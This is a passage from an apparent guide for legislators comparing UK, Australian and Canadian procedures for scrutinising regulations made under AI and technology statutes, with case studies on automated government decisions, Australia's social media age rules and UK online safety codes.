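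The UK has no default parliamentary procedure for regulations. Erskine May, the standard guide to Westminster procedure, notes in its chapter *Parliamentary control and scrutiny* that a great many UK regulations face no parliamentary control because the parent Act does not provide for any. If an AI bill contains a power to make regulations but specifies no procedure, a member should ask for one.

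Most regulations that Parliament can stop go through the negative procedure. The minister signs them and then "lays" them, or formally presents them to Parliament. Either house has 40 days to annul them, and if neither does, they stay in force. The Statutory Instruments Act 1946 sets this limit. Erskine May's *Time limits* explains that the count begins on the day of laying and pauses when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when both houses are away for more than four days. Weekends count, as do days when only one house is sitting.

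By convention, ministers leave at least 21 days between laying regulations and bringing them into force, so that people can prepare. The Hansard Society's *Living on a prayer (motion)* gives the example of a set that the Ministry of Justice laid on 18 November 2021 and brought into force on 9 December, exactly 21 days later. Legally, though, negative regulations can take effect on any date after laying, according to UK Parliament's *Procedures*.

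A "prayer" is a motion that an MP tables to have regulations annulled. UK Parliament's *What happens to statutory instruments under the negative procedure* explains why few prayers succeed. The government decides whether to find time for a debate, and if it holds the debate in a committee, it does not have to allow a vote in the Chamber afterwards. After the 40 days allowed for annulment, an MP can still propose a motion to revoke the regulations, but passing it does not itself cancel them.

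In a rarer draft version, the minister lays the text unsigned and has to wait 40 days before signing it. Either house can stop the rule during that time, before anyone has to obey it.

Under the affirmative procedure, the minister lays a draft and cannot sign it until both houses have approved it (only the Commons votes on tax regulations). There is no time limit, so a draft that never comes to a vote never becomes law. In the Commons, a committee of about 17 MPs usually debates the draft for up to 90 minutes, according to w4mp's *Legislation*, a guide for MPs' staff. The committee votes only on whether it "has considered" the regulations, and according to UK Parliament, they can go on to the next stage even if it votes against the motion. The Commons then decides whether to approve them in the Chamber, normally without another debate.

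The made affirmative procedure is for urgent cases. Regulations can take effect as soon as the minister signs them, but they lapse unless Parliament approves them within the period that the parent Act sets. The period is often 28 or 40 days, but urgent orders that correct a breach of human rights can last 120. One Treasury power, in the text on the legal database Better Regulation, requires a statement that the order is too urgent to wait for a vote. If an order under that power lapses, anything already done under it remains valid, and the Treasury can make a new order. A minister with such a power could therefore keep a rule in force without approval by replacing each order as it expires. An AI bill could prevent this by barring a second urgent order on the same subject unless both houses agree.

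The enhanced affirmative procedure, also called super-affirmative, adds a stage at which the text can still change. The details vary by Act. A draft legislative reform order lies before Parliament for 60 days while committees take evidence and report. The minister must then state whether anyone made representations, according to UK Parliament's *Super-affirmative pre-approval period ends*, and can lay a revised draft for the two houses to vote on. The minister must consider the committees' recommendations but can reject them. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the period is 40 or 60 days.

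Where Parliament can recommend a stricter procedure for regulations that replace former EU law, each house has ten sitting days to do so. A minister who disagrees must explain why in writing but can still use the procedure originally proposed.

### Tabling, disallowance and expiry in Australia

Australian regulations normally take effect without a vote. The department registers them on a public website, and they come into force the next day unless they specify another date. The minister then has six sitting days to table them in each house. Under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Legislation Act 2003* (2019), the regulations cease to have effect if the minister misses this deadline.

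In Australia, members of either house have 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow regulations, and the house has another 15 to deal with the motion, so the process can take 30 sitting days (Parliament of Australia). Any member can give notice, so a single senator can force a vote that the government must win to keep the regulations. If regulations are disallowed, the minister generally cannot remake them in substantially the same form for six months without the agreement of the house that rejected them, whereas a UK minister can bring back a corrected version of defeated regulations the next day.

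An Act can change the standard disallowance period or require a vote of approval. Even if an Act exempts regulations from disallowance, ministers must table them within six sitting days, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Delegated legislation*.

Most Australian regulations also expire on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after the tenth anniversary of their registration. Regulations registered in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, would normally last until 1 April 2033. Expiry therefore clears out old rules but does little to keep AI rules current. It can also leave a gap if the department is slow to replace a rule that is still needed. The law firm Maddocks says the Attorney-General's Department recommends tabling the replacement at least 30 sitting days before the old rule expires. Disallowance can take up to that long, so the department would know before the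 old rule expired whether the new one had been disallowed.

### Registration and revocation in Canada

Canadian departments usually publish draft regulations in the *Canada Gazette*, the official journal, and invite comments, often for 30 days. They do this as a matter of government policy. The *Statutory Instruments Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985) does not require it, although a particular Act can.

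The Statutory Instruments Act requires officials to check that draft regulations are legally authorized, make no unusual use of the power, respect rights and are well drafted. Once cabinet or the minister has made the regulations, the department has seven days to send them for registration. They normally cannot take effect before they are registered, and the government must publish them within 23 days after registration. Courts generally cannot convict anyone of breaking an unpublished regulation.

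Parliament has no vote at any of these stages. It can force the government to revoke a regulation only through the joint scrutiny committee's revocation process, which involves 30 days' notice and 15 sitting days in each house. If a minister files a motion against revocation, the house debates it for no more than an hour and then votes. Once both houses agree to revocation, the government normally has 30 days to carry it out.

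A Canadian regulation can also change without these procedures. The Statutory Instruments Act, like the UK's product safety Act, lets regulations adopt an outside body's document along with its later versions. The government does not have to register or publish those versions, but the department must keep the document accessible, and a company cannot face a penalty over a version it had no access to. A department that writes a technical document itself can generally incorporate only a fixed version.

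### The same rule under six procedures

Suppose an Act requires developers of listed kinds of AI agent to report break-ins within 24 hours, and lets the minister add to the list. The minister wants to add agents that can move money between bank accounts. Officials finish the draft regulations on Monday 1 March 2027 (day 0).

The legal limits below are real, but the dates depend on some assumptions:

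- In the UK, both houses are away from 26 March to 11 April and from 28 May to 6 June. Getting an affirmative vote through both houses takes six weeks, not counting recesses. The period for approving urgent regulations is 28 days.
- In Australia, both houses sit on 60 days a year, spread evenly at five a month, and the minister tables the rule at once.
- In Canada, the department publishes the draft on 6 March, takes comments for 30 days and spends another eight weeks on the responses.

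| Procedure | Rule in force | Last day for Parliament to stop it | The rule fails if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK negative | 22 March, day 21 (convention); 2 March is legal | 26 April, day 56 (law) | Either house votes to annul it |
| UK affirmative | 30 April, day 60 (assumed) | 29 April, day 59 (assumed) | Either house rejects it or never votes |
| UK made affirmative | 1 March, day 0 (law) | 14 April, day 44 (law) | Either house rejects it or does not approve it in time |
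| UK enhanced affirmative | 16 July, day 137 (60 days by law, the rest assumed) | 15 July, day 136 (assumed) | Either house rejects it or never votes, or the minister drops it |
| Australian disallowance | 2 March, day 1 (law) | About 1 June to give notice and 1 September to vote (sitting days by law, dates assumed) | Either house disallows it or leaves a notice unresolved |
| Canadian regulation | 2 June, day 93 (practice and assumption); day 0 is legal | None | The joint committee proposes revocation and both houses agree, by vote or default |

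The UK negative and affirmative procedures give Parliament almost the same amount of time. Its last chance to reject the rule comes on 26 April under the negative procedure and 29 April under the affirmative. Under the negative procedure, however, developers have already had to obey the rule for five weeks by then. Requiring a vote first delays the duty by about 39 days, but it means nobody spends money complying with a rule that Parliament then rejects.

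The enhanced procedure takes four and a half months. Its timetable gave the minister one week to revise the draft after the 60 days ended, and another week's delay would probably push the votes past the start of the summer recess and into September. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every five months, so this is a long wait for a rule about computer break-ins. The same wait might be reasonable for a decision on whether agents may manage people's pensions.

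Only the urgent UK rule takes effect sooner than the Australian one, which could still be disallowed six months later. Actual sitting weeks are clustered, so the dates could be several weeks earlier or later.

The Canadian rule has no such period of uncertainty, because Parliament has no deadline and can do little quickly. Suppose the joint committee gave notice on 2 June, the day the rule took effect. The 30 days would end in July, after both houses had left for the summer. They would not normally return until late September. Because the Senate usually sits only about three days a week, the 15 sitting days would then run until about the end of October. The government would have 30 more days to act, so the rule could stay in force until late November even if no minister opposed revocation.

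### Which rules deserve a vote

In 1973 a joint committee of the UK Parliament set out three reasons for expecting more scrutiny of a rule-making power, which Erskine May still cites: the power can substantially affect an Act, it can impose or increase tax, or it is especially important for some other reason, such as creating serious criminal offences.

A power in an AI statute to change who has to obey a duty, raise a maximum penalty or remove a protection should normally need a parliamentary vote. A power to change the form on which companies report an incident should not normally need one. Test methods and compute thresholds are harder cases, since a technical-looking number can decide whether a company is regulated at all. It helps if the bill makes the procedure depend on the effect of the regulations, for example by requiring a vote on any that bring more people under a duty or release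 people from one.

Ministers tend to present the affirmative procedure as a strong safeguard. During the Commons committee stage of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in February 2026, the minister promised to consult before making regulations that widen the bill's scope, then put them to a vote, then phase them in where possible, and said that Parliament would have "the final say" (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026)).

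This is correct in law, but members cannot amend the text, and few would reject a useful rule over one omission. The decisive Commons vote normally takes place without debate, after the draft has been considered by a committee that cannot reject it. A member who mainly wants to change the wording would do better with the enhanced procedure, or with a duty to publish the draft and respond to comments.

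The ordinary affirmative procedure still guarantees a debate, which the negative procedure does not, and a minister has to defend the rule in public before it applies. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments also reports before the Lords vote. These safeguards are probably worth the 39 days when a rule extends a duty to a new industry, but not when it corrects a definition that everyone agrees is out of date.

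Drafters sometimes require a vote only the first time a minister uses a power, reasoning that the first regulations contain most of the policy and later ones usually adjust it. The European Union (Withdrawal Agreement) Act 2020 does this for several powers over residence rights, as Better Regulation's *Schedule 4, Part 1 Procedure* sets out. Both houses must approve the first regulations and any later ones that amend an Act, while the rest go through the negative procedure.

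The assumption that the first regulations matter most is shaky for AI. A minister could start with a short, uncontroversial list of agents, win the vote, and add the most important products a year later under the negative procedure. The rule on bank agents would be a later use of the power. A better clause would require a vote on the first regulations and on any later ones that add or remove a class or increase a penalty.

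### How the procedures go wrong

On 14 July 2020 the UK government announced that people in England would have to wear face coverings in shops from 24 July. It made the regulations on 23 July under an urgent procedure. The Commons had begun its summer recess the day before, so MPs could not vote until September. The pandemic was a real emergency, but ten days was long enough to publish the text and hold a short debate. A minister who announces a new AI duty weeks ahead and then uses the urgent procedure should have to explain why they did not put the regulations before Parliament in that time.

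Urgent regulations can also pile up before a deadline. The Hansard Society's *Scrutiny of Statutory Instruments in the spotlight following Supreme Court judgement* describes how, in October 2019, the government scheduled a batch of urgent Brexit regulations for approval by both houses before Parliament was due to be prorogued. The planned exit date of 31 October left little time, and members had to deal with the whole batch in a few days.

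A bill can make unnecessary use of the urgent procedure less likely by defining urgency and requiring the minister to publish reasons for using the procedure. For AI agents, the test might be a serious risk that harm would occur before both houses could vote.

UK ministers should lay regulations before they take effect unless it is essential to act sooner, in which case they must notify Parliament and explain why. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments can report unjustifiable delay in laying or notifying (UK Parliament), and it usually reports breaches of the 21-day convention too. These reports may embarrass the government, but they do not cancel the regulations. The Australian rule is tougher because regulations that miss the tabling deadline lapse automatically.

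Pausing the 40 days during a recess protects Parliament's time to vote, but the rule can still take effect before the houses return. If a minister laid the rule on bank agents on Thursday 22 July 2027 and kept to the 21-day convention, it would come into force on 12 August. If both houses returned on 6 September, developers would have had to comply for 25 days before any MP could ask for a debate in the Chamber. A recess also extends the time a rule made under the urgent procedure can stay in force without approval. A bill could require that AI regulations laid in a recess take effect only after both houses have sat for a stated number of days, unless the minister certifies an emergency.

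One set of regulations can contain dozens of unrelated changes, and members of the UK Parliament have to accept or reject them all together. In 2019 a single set of Brexit regulations on product safety and measurement ran to more than 600 pages, so a 90-minute debate would have allowed about nine seconds a page. A minister could put the rule on bank agents in the same document as a fee increase and an exemption for government departments.

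Australian and Canadian members, unlike UK members, can strike out part of a set of regulations and leave the rest. UK members can ask the minister to withdraw the set and lay the controversial part separately. This is easiest before the affirmative debate, while the text is still a draft. They can also try to prevent the problem by amending the bill to require separate regulations for any change to who is covered.

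## Examining the regulations once they are made

Once a minister has made regulations, members usually have only a few weeks to examine them and try to stop them. In that time they can find a specific fault and press the minister to fix it, but they can't rewrite the text. AI statutes provide few examples of this, since Canada's AIDA lapsed before it produced any regulations. The closest cases are Australia's rules on automated immigration and biosecurity decisions, its minimum age for social media, and the UK's online safety codes.

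### Six questions to ask

A reader can put the same questions to almost any instrument, the general name for a set of regulations or a similar legal document.

| Question | Where to look | Sign of a problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it within the power? | The section of the Act that its opening lines cite | A rule has no clear link to that section |
| Does it do what ministers told Parliament? | Speeches and letters on the bill, and any delegated powers memorandum | A promise appears in a letter but not in the instrument |
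| Has the minister published the evidence? | The explanatory document and any impact assessment | The evidence supports having a rule, but not this threshold or exemption |
| Whom did the minister consult? | The same documents, and the government's response to the consultation | They list names but no objections |
| Can affected people seek review? | The instrument and the parent Act | People can challenge a decision only in court, or get no reasons for it |
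| Does it rely on outside documents? | Definitions, and phrases such as "as amended from time to time" | Somebody can change the document without telling Parliament |

Even when regulations are clearly within the power, members can ask why the matter is not in an Act, but the answer may be circular. In 2024 Australia's Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation asked this 12 times, and eight of the replies relied on the Act's permission to settle the matter by regulation. The committee did not accept this as a justification.

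The UK's 2026 regulations on permits for self-driving passenger services are a good example of regulations accompanied by published evidence. The Department for Transport consulted from July to September 2025, received 169 responses and published its reply alongside the regulations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body, had already judged the case for regulating fit for purpose, but its *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* explains that this verdict covers the evidence, not the policy. The regulations allow permits to last up to five years, while the department plans 12 to 18 months for the first pilots. Members who regard the shorter period as a safeguard may want to check whether it is in the regulations or only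 in the department's plans.

Departments can describe a decision in a way that makes merits review look unnecessary. In merits review, an independent tribunal decides the case again, whereas a court normally checks only whether the decision was lawful. The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation's *Delegated Legislation Monitor 4 of 2024* (2024) records a dispute over regulations on storing greenhouse gases under the seabed. The minister said that refusing a company's site plan needed no merits review because it was only a preliminary step towards a licence. The committee replied that a company could not operate without an approved plan and would commit an offence if it tried. An AI law could raise the same issue if a developer needed a regulator to approve its safety plan before releasing a model.

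For automated decisions, the outside document that matters most may be the computer program's own rules, which officials can change without making new regulations.

### Why a Senate committee objected to automated decisions

Governments write instruments on automation partly because it is not always clear that a computer can legally decide anything. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, the law professor Paul Daly describes an Australian tax case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, in which most of the judges found that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because it had not involved "a mental process of reaching a conclusion". A law that authorises automation removes this doubt, but Daly points out that decision-makers must still follow the other principles of administrative law.

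One such principle is that officials must not "fetter" a discretion. If the law leaves a decision to an official's judgement, the official must consider each case on its merits and cannot decide them all in advance with a fixed rule. Suppose a university official may accept fees paid late "for good reason". If she programs a computer to refuse everyone who is more than 30 days late, it will refuse a student who spent two months in hospital without anyone considering the reason.

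The Australian Parliament's *Principle (c)*, the Senate committee's guideline, accepts technology that assists a decision, but not instruments that automate a discretionary decision unless the discretion is very narrow and has objective criteria.

A reasonable reply is that human officials also follow internal policies, which is generally lawful if they remain willing to make exceptions, and that a program could refer unusual cases to a person. However, an ordinary program can refer only the cases its designers coded it to recognise as unusual. A modern AI model might detect the hospital stay in the student's letter, but officials might then be unable to say what criteria it applied.

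#### Biosecurity

The Biosecurity (Electronic Decisions) Determination 2023 let a computer program make decisions under four provisions of Australia's Biosecurity Act 2015, which allow officers to require people to answer questions or hand over documents about arriving aircraft and ships. The department said the decisions were routine and needed no subjective assessment. It listed safeguards, but the committee could not tell how they would work. One safeguard allowed an officer to replace a computer's decision with one that was "more appropriate in the circumstances". The committee asked the agriculture minister what an officer would consider when replacing a decision, how the program weighed its criteria, and how the department would find and correct mistakes.

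The minister gave fairly specific answers over several rounds of letters. When a ship files its report before arriving, the program applies objective criteria to decide whether the ship must also complete a questionnaire. A human officer uses the completed questionnaire to assess the risk before the ship enters port. The department audits the program's decisions, and people can query them.

The minister added the details to the instrument's explanatory statement, which the committee now treats as an example of best practice, but the rule did not change. This was probably enough, because an unnecessary questionnaire only gives a ship's crew some extra paperwork. Failing to ask a risky ship for information would be a worse mistake, so the audits need to check for that as well.

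#### Visa condition 8208

Visa condition 8208 stops a visa holder from studying a critical technology unless the minister approves the study in writing. The minister must first judge that there is no "unreasonable" risk of the student passing the technology to people who should not have it. In February 2024 a short instrument allowed a computer program to make any decision, or exercise any power, relating to the condition.

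Deciding whether a risk is unreasonable clearly requires judgement. The committee warned that a program might fetter the minister's discretion by "inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". The explanatory statement did little more than restate the effect of the instrument. According to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*, the committee sought assurances from Clare O'Neil, then the home affairs minister, that the tool would not completely automate discretionary decisions.

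The existing safeguards were also weak. If the program malfunctioned, the minister could substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant, but had no duty to consider doing so. An applicant could seek merits review of a refusal, but it was unclear whether the program would produce written reasons, which the applicant would need to argue against the refusal.

The government replied that no computer was making these decisions yet. If it automated them, computers would approve applications but never refuse them, and people would handle complex or sensitive cases. It did not disclose the criteria the program would use, because it regarded them as sensitive. There is good reason to keep them secret, since a foreign government could coach applicants to meet published criteria.

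Automating only approvals protects applicants, but the purpose of the condition is to stop sensitive technology from leaving the country. If the program wrongly approves someone, that person has no reason to appeal, and the mistake may never be discovered. An official who receives an application that the program did not approve may also treat the lack of approval as a warning sign, so the program could still influence refusals.

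The instrument did not include the promise to automate only approvals, so a later minister could still use it to automate refusals. The committee noted that it can examine an instrument only once, at registration, so it would have nothing new to examine if a minister broke the promise. It also could not threaten disallowance, because the instrument was exempt from it.

The committee obtained an undertaking to add the government's answers on safeguards to the explanatory statement, and drew its remaining concerns to the Senate's attention. The undertaking improved the explanation but put no new limit on the power. Members could have asked for an instrument that covered only approvals or, if the Act did not allow that, for an amendment to the Act.

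The committee may have more influence on instruments that officials have yet to write. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision-making* (2025), guidance from the office that drafts federal bills, tells departments that Senate committees will ask whether an automated decision involves discretion and whether automation could fetter it. It also says departments should take advice from the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a clause that would automate such a decision. By March 2026 the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) had added a point about systems that use AI.

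### Australia's minimum age for social media

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s comes from a framework statute under which rules have already been made. The Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024 requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Parliament set the age, the duty and the maximum penalty in the Act. It defined the platforms broadly, as services with a significant purpose of letting people interact socially online, and let the minister adjust the scope by making rules.

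Parliament passed the bill in November 2024, eight days after its introduction. The Senate's Environment and Communications Legislation Committee held one hearing and recommended passing the bill with changes, including a limit on platforms demanding identity documents. The Senate added such a limit, but the committee was only partly responsible because the opposition had also pressed for it.

The Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills had almost no time for its usual exchange with the minister on the minimum age bill, and any reply would have come too late to affect the senators' votes. The exchange often takes two issues of the committee's digest. The committee's *Index of Bills Considered by the Committee* (2024) shows, for example, that it sought a response on automated decisions and other powers in the Aged Care Bill in one issue and returned to them in the next.

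#### How the exemptions changed

When ministers introduced the bill, they said they would exempt messaging services, online games and services that support health and education, and named YouTube as an exempt service. In June 2025 the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, advised against exempting YouTube, partly because children had reported seeing harmful content there. On 29 July the communications minister, Anika Wells, signed the Australian Government's *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules 2025* (2025), which did not exempt YouTube.

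The exempt classes include services designed mainly for messaging, calling, gaming, product reviews, professional networking, education or health, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Rules 2025 enters into force* (2025). Carrying advertising does not affect whether a service is exempt.

Dropping the YouTube exemption was lawful, and the minister had better advice than her predecessor had when Parliament voted. The change also shows the benefit of a rule-making power, since the government could change its mind before the duty began on 10 December 2025 without passing another Act. But a senator who had voted for the bill because YouTube would be exempt had no good way to object. The Australian Government tabled the rules in the Senate on 31 July, and either house could have disallowed them. Disallowing the whole set would have removed the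 other exemptions, probably bringing messaging apps under the ban, and would not have restored YouTube's. Either house could have removed a single exemption, such as the one for games, but could not add one.

The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) for the rules cites research on children's health, including a study in which adolescents who used social media for at least five hours a day were 31% more likely to be unhappy with their weight. This correlation does not show that social media caused the unhappiness, but it gives some support for limiting children's use. It does not help to decide which services the limit should cover, for example whether to exempt a game in which strangers can chat but not a video site. Members examining exemptions should look for evidence about the exempt services.

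The scope changed again on 26 March 2026, 106 days after the duty began. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Amendment Rules 2026 enter into force* (2026), the test now also considers features such as recommended content, endless scrolling, "likes" and posts that disappear after a set time. If a service must both meet the Act's definition and have one of these features, a plain discussion board could now fall outside the ban. A test based on features is arguably better than one based on purpose because it targets the designs that keep children online, but companies can remove or rename a feature more easily than they can change a service's purpose.

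On the regulator's advice, the minister removed YouTube's exemption in March. Neither house disallowed the 2025 rules, so parliamentary scrutiny produced no visible change to them. The delegated legislation committee publishes a yearly index of the instruments on which it has raised concerns, where readers can check whether it wrote to the minister.

### UK online safety codes

The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to write codes of practice that recommend ways for services to deal with illegal content. Services may choose other methods, but a service that takes all the relevant steps in a code counts as complying with the law. On 1 June 2026 the government laid changes to these codes before Parliament to tackle intimate images shared without the subject's consent.

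The changes recommend hash-matching for services with a medium or high risk of this abuse. Software turns each known image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and compares new uploads with a database of these fingerprints. The service can then remove matches without a person checking every upload, and victims have less need to report the same picture repeatedly. Some versions can also find copies of known AI-generated deepfakes.

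The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Sixth Report* (2026) drew the changes to the House's special attention because of public interest in the subject, and did not allege a fault. The committee asked the department what had happened to related measures that the Prime Minister had announced in February, including a duty to take down such images within 48 hours. The department replied that the government had since put them into effect through existing online safety law and the Crime and Policing Act, and that further code changes would follow in the autumn. The committee obtained this information for the House, but the text of the changes stayed the same.

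Ofcom consulted on additional safety measures between June and October 2025. In May 2026 it published a statement on the new measure's expected impact and the feedback it had received, so the changes do well on evidence and consultation. The hash database deserves more attention because it works like an outside document that changes constantly, and nobody could sensibly publish it or put each new entry to Parliament. If someone adds a lawful picture by mistake, several services might remove it at once. A member could ask who can add entries and how a person can get a wrong entry deleted.

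The committee published its report on 25 June, which left about two weeks of the usual 40 days for either house to object. Peers sometimes debate a code much later. On 30 October 2025 Lord Clement-Jones moved a motion regretting gaps in the child safety code for search services, which the same committee had also drawn to the House's special attention. Hansard's *Motion to Regret* (2025) records that he also complained about how long the debate had taken to happen. The children's codes had applied since July, and a motion of regret cannot cancel a code, so the committee's work led to a debate but no change.

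Peers have also asked to see regulations before the government lays them. In July 2025 they debated rules on which organisations could bring "super-complaints" about widespread problems to Ofcom. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) quotes a peer who asked the minister whether there had been time for expert select committees to see the text in advance, and who thanked the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee for its unusually long report. Early sight of a draft is useful because the department can still correct it without withdrawing anything.

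### The UK regulations that order an AI code

The UK has also made regulations that deal directly with AI, requiring the Information Commissioner to write a code of practice on using personal data in AI and automated decisions. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) reports that the government laid them on 21 April 2026 and that they came into force on 12 May. Two committees examined them the following week, according to UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated* (2026) record. A new session of Parliament had begun in the meantime, which probably explains why the committees examined the regulations after they had taken effect.

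The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee gave the regulations only an "information paragraph". The committee uses these for instruments that raise no concerns but are substantial enough to mention, according to UK Parliament's *Information paragraph provided by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee*. The committee obtained no change to the regulations and no undertaking. This is understandable because the regulations mainly require a regulator to write a document.

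However, the regulations left a lot for the regulator to decide. On the day the government laid them, the minister, Ian Murray, wrote to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that they did not define AI because there was no single agreed definition and he wanted the regulator to have discretion. His letter is quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026). The code must cover children's data, and the expert panel that reviews it may not consider national security. Murray called such codes authoritative but non-binding.

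Companies will probably take the code seriously anyway. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter advises organisations to start assessing their AI tools now, including those bought from other companies. Its warnings also cover overseas firms that offer AI services to people in the UK.

Members should have a better opportunity to examine the code when the finished version reaches Parliament, because the Data Protection Act 2018 lets either house reject it within 40 days. The regulator must also publish an impact assessment with the code. By then they will be able to see how the code treats the term "AI", which companies it affects and what those companies are expected to do, so members should save most of their questions for that stage.

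## What the evidence shows about executive overreach

Cases like the lost YouTube exemption are on record because somebody objected or asked questions. They can't show how often ministers overreach, because nobody writes up the hundreds of regulations that cause no trouble. Measuring that requires dated counts, each with a total to divide by. The right count depends on whether the complaint is that a bill gives ministers too much power, that a minister breached the terms of a power, or that a minister lawfully settled something Parliament should have decided.

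Nearly all the available figures describe delegated powers in general, and only a few concern AI.

### Powers wider than they need to be

The number of powers in a bill, or of Acts that ministers amend, is a poor measure of how wide a power is. The Hansard Society cites 2013 regulations that amended 18 Acts at once, mostly to replace the names of old welfare benefits with Universal Credit, a change that Parliament had already approved. By contrast, the Football Governance Bill of 2024 left one term, "English football", undefined, but that term determines which clubs have to obey the law. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee complained about the missing definition.

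The best substitute for a direct measure of overreach is the judgment of the Lords committee that reads every bill. Its judgment carries some weight because the committee isn't automatically hostile to ministers. It has occasionally even recommended adding a Henry VIII power to a bill.

A proper rate requires the number of bills that the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examined, the number it criticised, and the number of its recommendations that ministers accepted. The clearest UK figure, an acceptance rate of about 30% in the 2019–21 session, is now old. For the 2024–26 session, the starting point is the committee's *5th Report* (2026), its end-of-session report, published on 17 July. Ministers reply bill by bill, often in an appendix to a later report, so checking a rate means reading the replies one at a time. The government's count of 29 late replies between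 September 2024 and March 2026 can't be used here because it excludes this committee, according to Parallel Parliament.

An acceptance rate also gives every recommendation equal weight. If ministers accepted nine of a committee's recommendations on an AI bill, all about procedure, but rejected a tenth to define "high-risk" in the Act, the rate would be 90% even though they had rejected the most important one. Something like this happened with the product safety bill, where ministers made concessions on consultation but kept the main powers.

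Comparing sessions is also risky. The Hansard Society warns that newly elected governments are especially prone to framework bills, because ministers want to be seen to act before they have finished the policy. The 2024–26 session was the first under a new government, which introduced its Employment Rights Bill within 100 days, while Brexit and the pandemic dominated 2019–21. It would therefore be hard to tell whether a difference in rates between the two sessions reflected ministers' habits or their circumstances.

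The Scottish Parliament's Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee reported on the powers in 20 bills at their first stage between May 2025 and April 2026. It was worried enough about two of them to question the member in charge in person, and the provisions at issue in both bills changed at the next stage. One of the two bills came from a backbencher, Graham Simpson, so the sample contains only one case of a minister's power changing after such questioning, and that change may have had other causes.

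Australia's Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Bills indexes the bills on which it comments, so readers can count its objections. To find out whether a bill then changed, they have to compare versions of the text.

### Powers that ministers exceeded

Illegality is the easiest kind of overreach to define, and the UK has a good count of suspected cases. *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, published by the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments in April 2026, covers the whole 2024–26 session, in which the committee examined 1,324 instruments and reported 138 (about 10%). The most common grounds were a failure to follow proper legislative practice (52) and defective drafting (49). The committee doubted whether the minister had the legal power in 21 cases, or 1.6% of those examined, and found an unusual or unexpected use of a power in four.

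These are doubts, not rulings. Among the doubtful instruments, the five that the committee also reported on other grounds cover directors' pay and company audits, court procedure, NHS pharmacies, carbon dioxide storage licences, and disciplinary rules for the Ministry of Defence's police force. Mistakes in rules like these can matter a great deal to the people affected, but they look more like drafting problems than ministers grabbing power.

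The share of instruments the committee reported varied widely between departments. It reported 8 of the Ministry of Defence's 22 instruments and none of the tax authority's 18. It reported 2 of 33 from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which handled the government's AI legislation for most of the session. With totals this small, one more badly drafted instrument can move a department's rate by several percentage points.

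Only one of the 138 was a draft under the affirmative procedure, because departments routinely send such drafts to the committee's lawyers before laying them, and ministers can fix problems before anyone publishes a criticism. A low rate for affirmative regulations therefore partly reflects how well this private checking works. The checking is also an argument for the affirmative procedure, though one ministers seldom make, because a second set of lawyers sees the text while it can still be changed.

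#### The protest regulations

In the best-known recent UK court case on executive overreach, ministers lost even though both houses of Parliament had approved their regulations under the affirmative procedure. British police can impose conditions on a protest that may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community", and a 2022 Act let the Home Secretary define that phrase by regulations. Early in 2023 the government tried to lower the threshold through amendments to the Public Order Bill, but the House of Lords voted them down. A few months later the Home Secretary made much the same change by regulations, under which any disruption that was "more than minor" could count as serious.

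The campaign group Liberty sued, and in May 2024 the High Court ruled that the regulations were unlawful. The power allowed ministers to explain what "serious" meant, and in ordinary usage something can be more than minor without being serious. The Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in May 2025. The High Court had suspended its order during the appeal, so the police could use the unlawful definition for almost two years.

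The courts stopped the minister because Parliament had put the word "serious" in the Act. If the Act had referred to "prescribed disruption", Liberty would probably have lost. For many critics, the real overreach was the minister's use of regulations to reverse a parliamentary defeat, but the High Court did not treat that as unlawful in itself.

#### Canada's test

The Supreme Court of Canada changed the test for reviewing regulations in Auer v. Auer, decided in November 2024. A divorced father argued that the federal child support guidelines made him pay too much, and that cabinet had no power to make them in that form. Under an earlier ruling, a challenger more or less had to show that a regulation was "irrelevant", "extraneous" or "completely unrelated" to the purpose of the Act. Judges now ask whether the regulation rests on a reasonable interpretation of the power to make it, given the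 Act's wording and overall purpose. They still start by presuming that the regulation is valid, and they do not consider whether the policy is wise.

The father lost, largely because the Divorce Act gives cabinet very broad power over child support. The new test is a little easier for challengers to meet, but when a power is broad enough, almost any regulation is a reasonable use of it.

Neither case concerns AI, but both bear on how to read any future court record of AI regulations. If ministers rarely lose, they may have kept within their powers, or Parliament may have granted powers too wide to exceed. A ruling also requires a claimant with money and a reason to sue. Companies burdened by a rule are more likely to have both than people who lose a protection, so unlawful relaxations will tend to reach court less often than unlawful burdens, although Liberty's case shows that a charity can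 sometimes bring the claim instead.

### Major policy without a real decision

There is no agreed list of decisions that belong in an Act, so researchers cannot directly count how often ministers make those decisions by regulation. Instead, they usually count how often a parliament rejects regulations and how often it has no opportunity to reject them.

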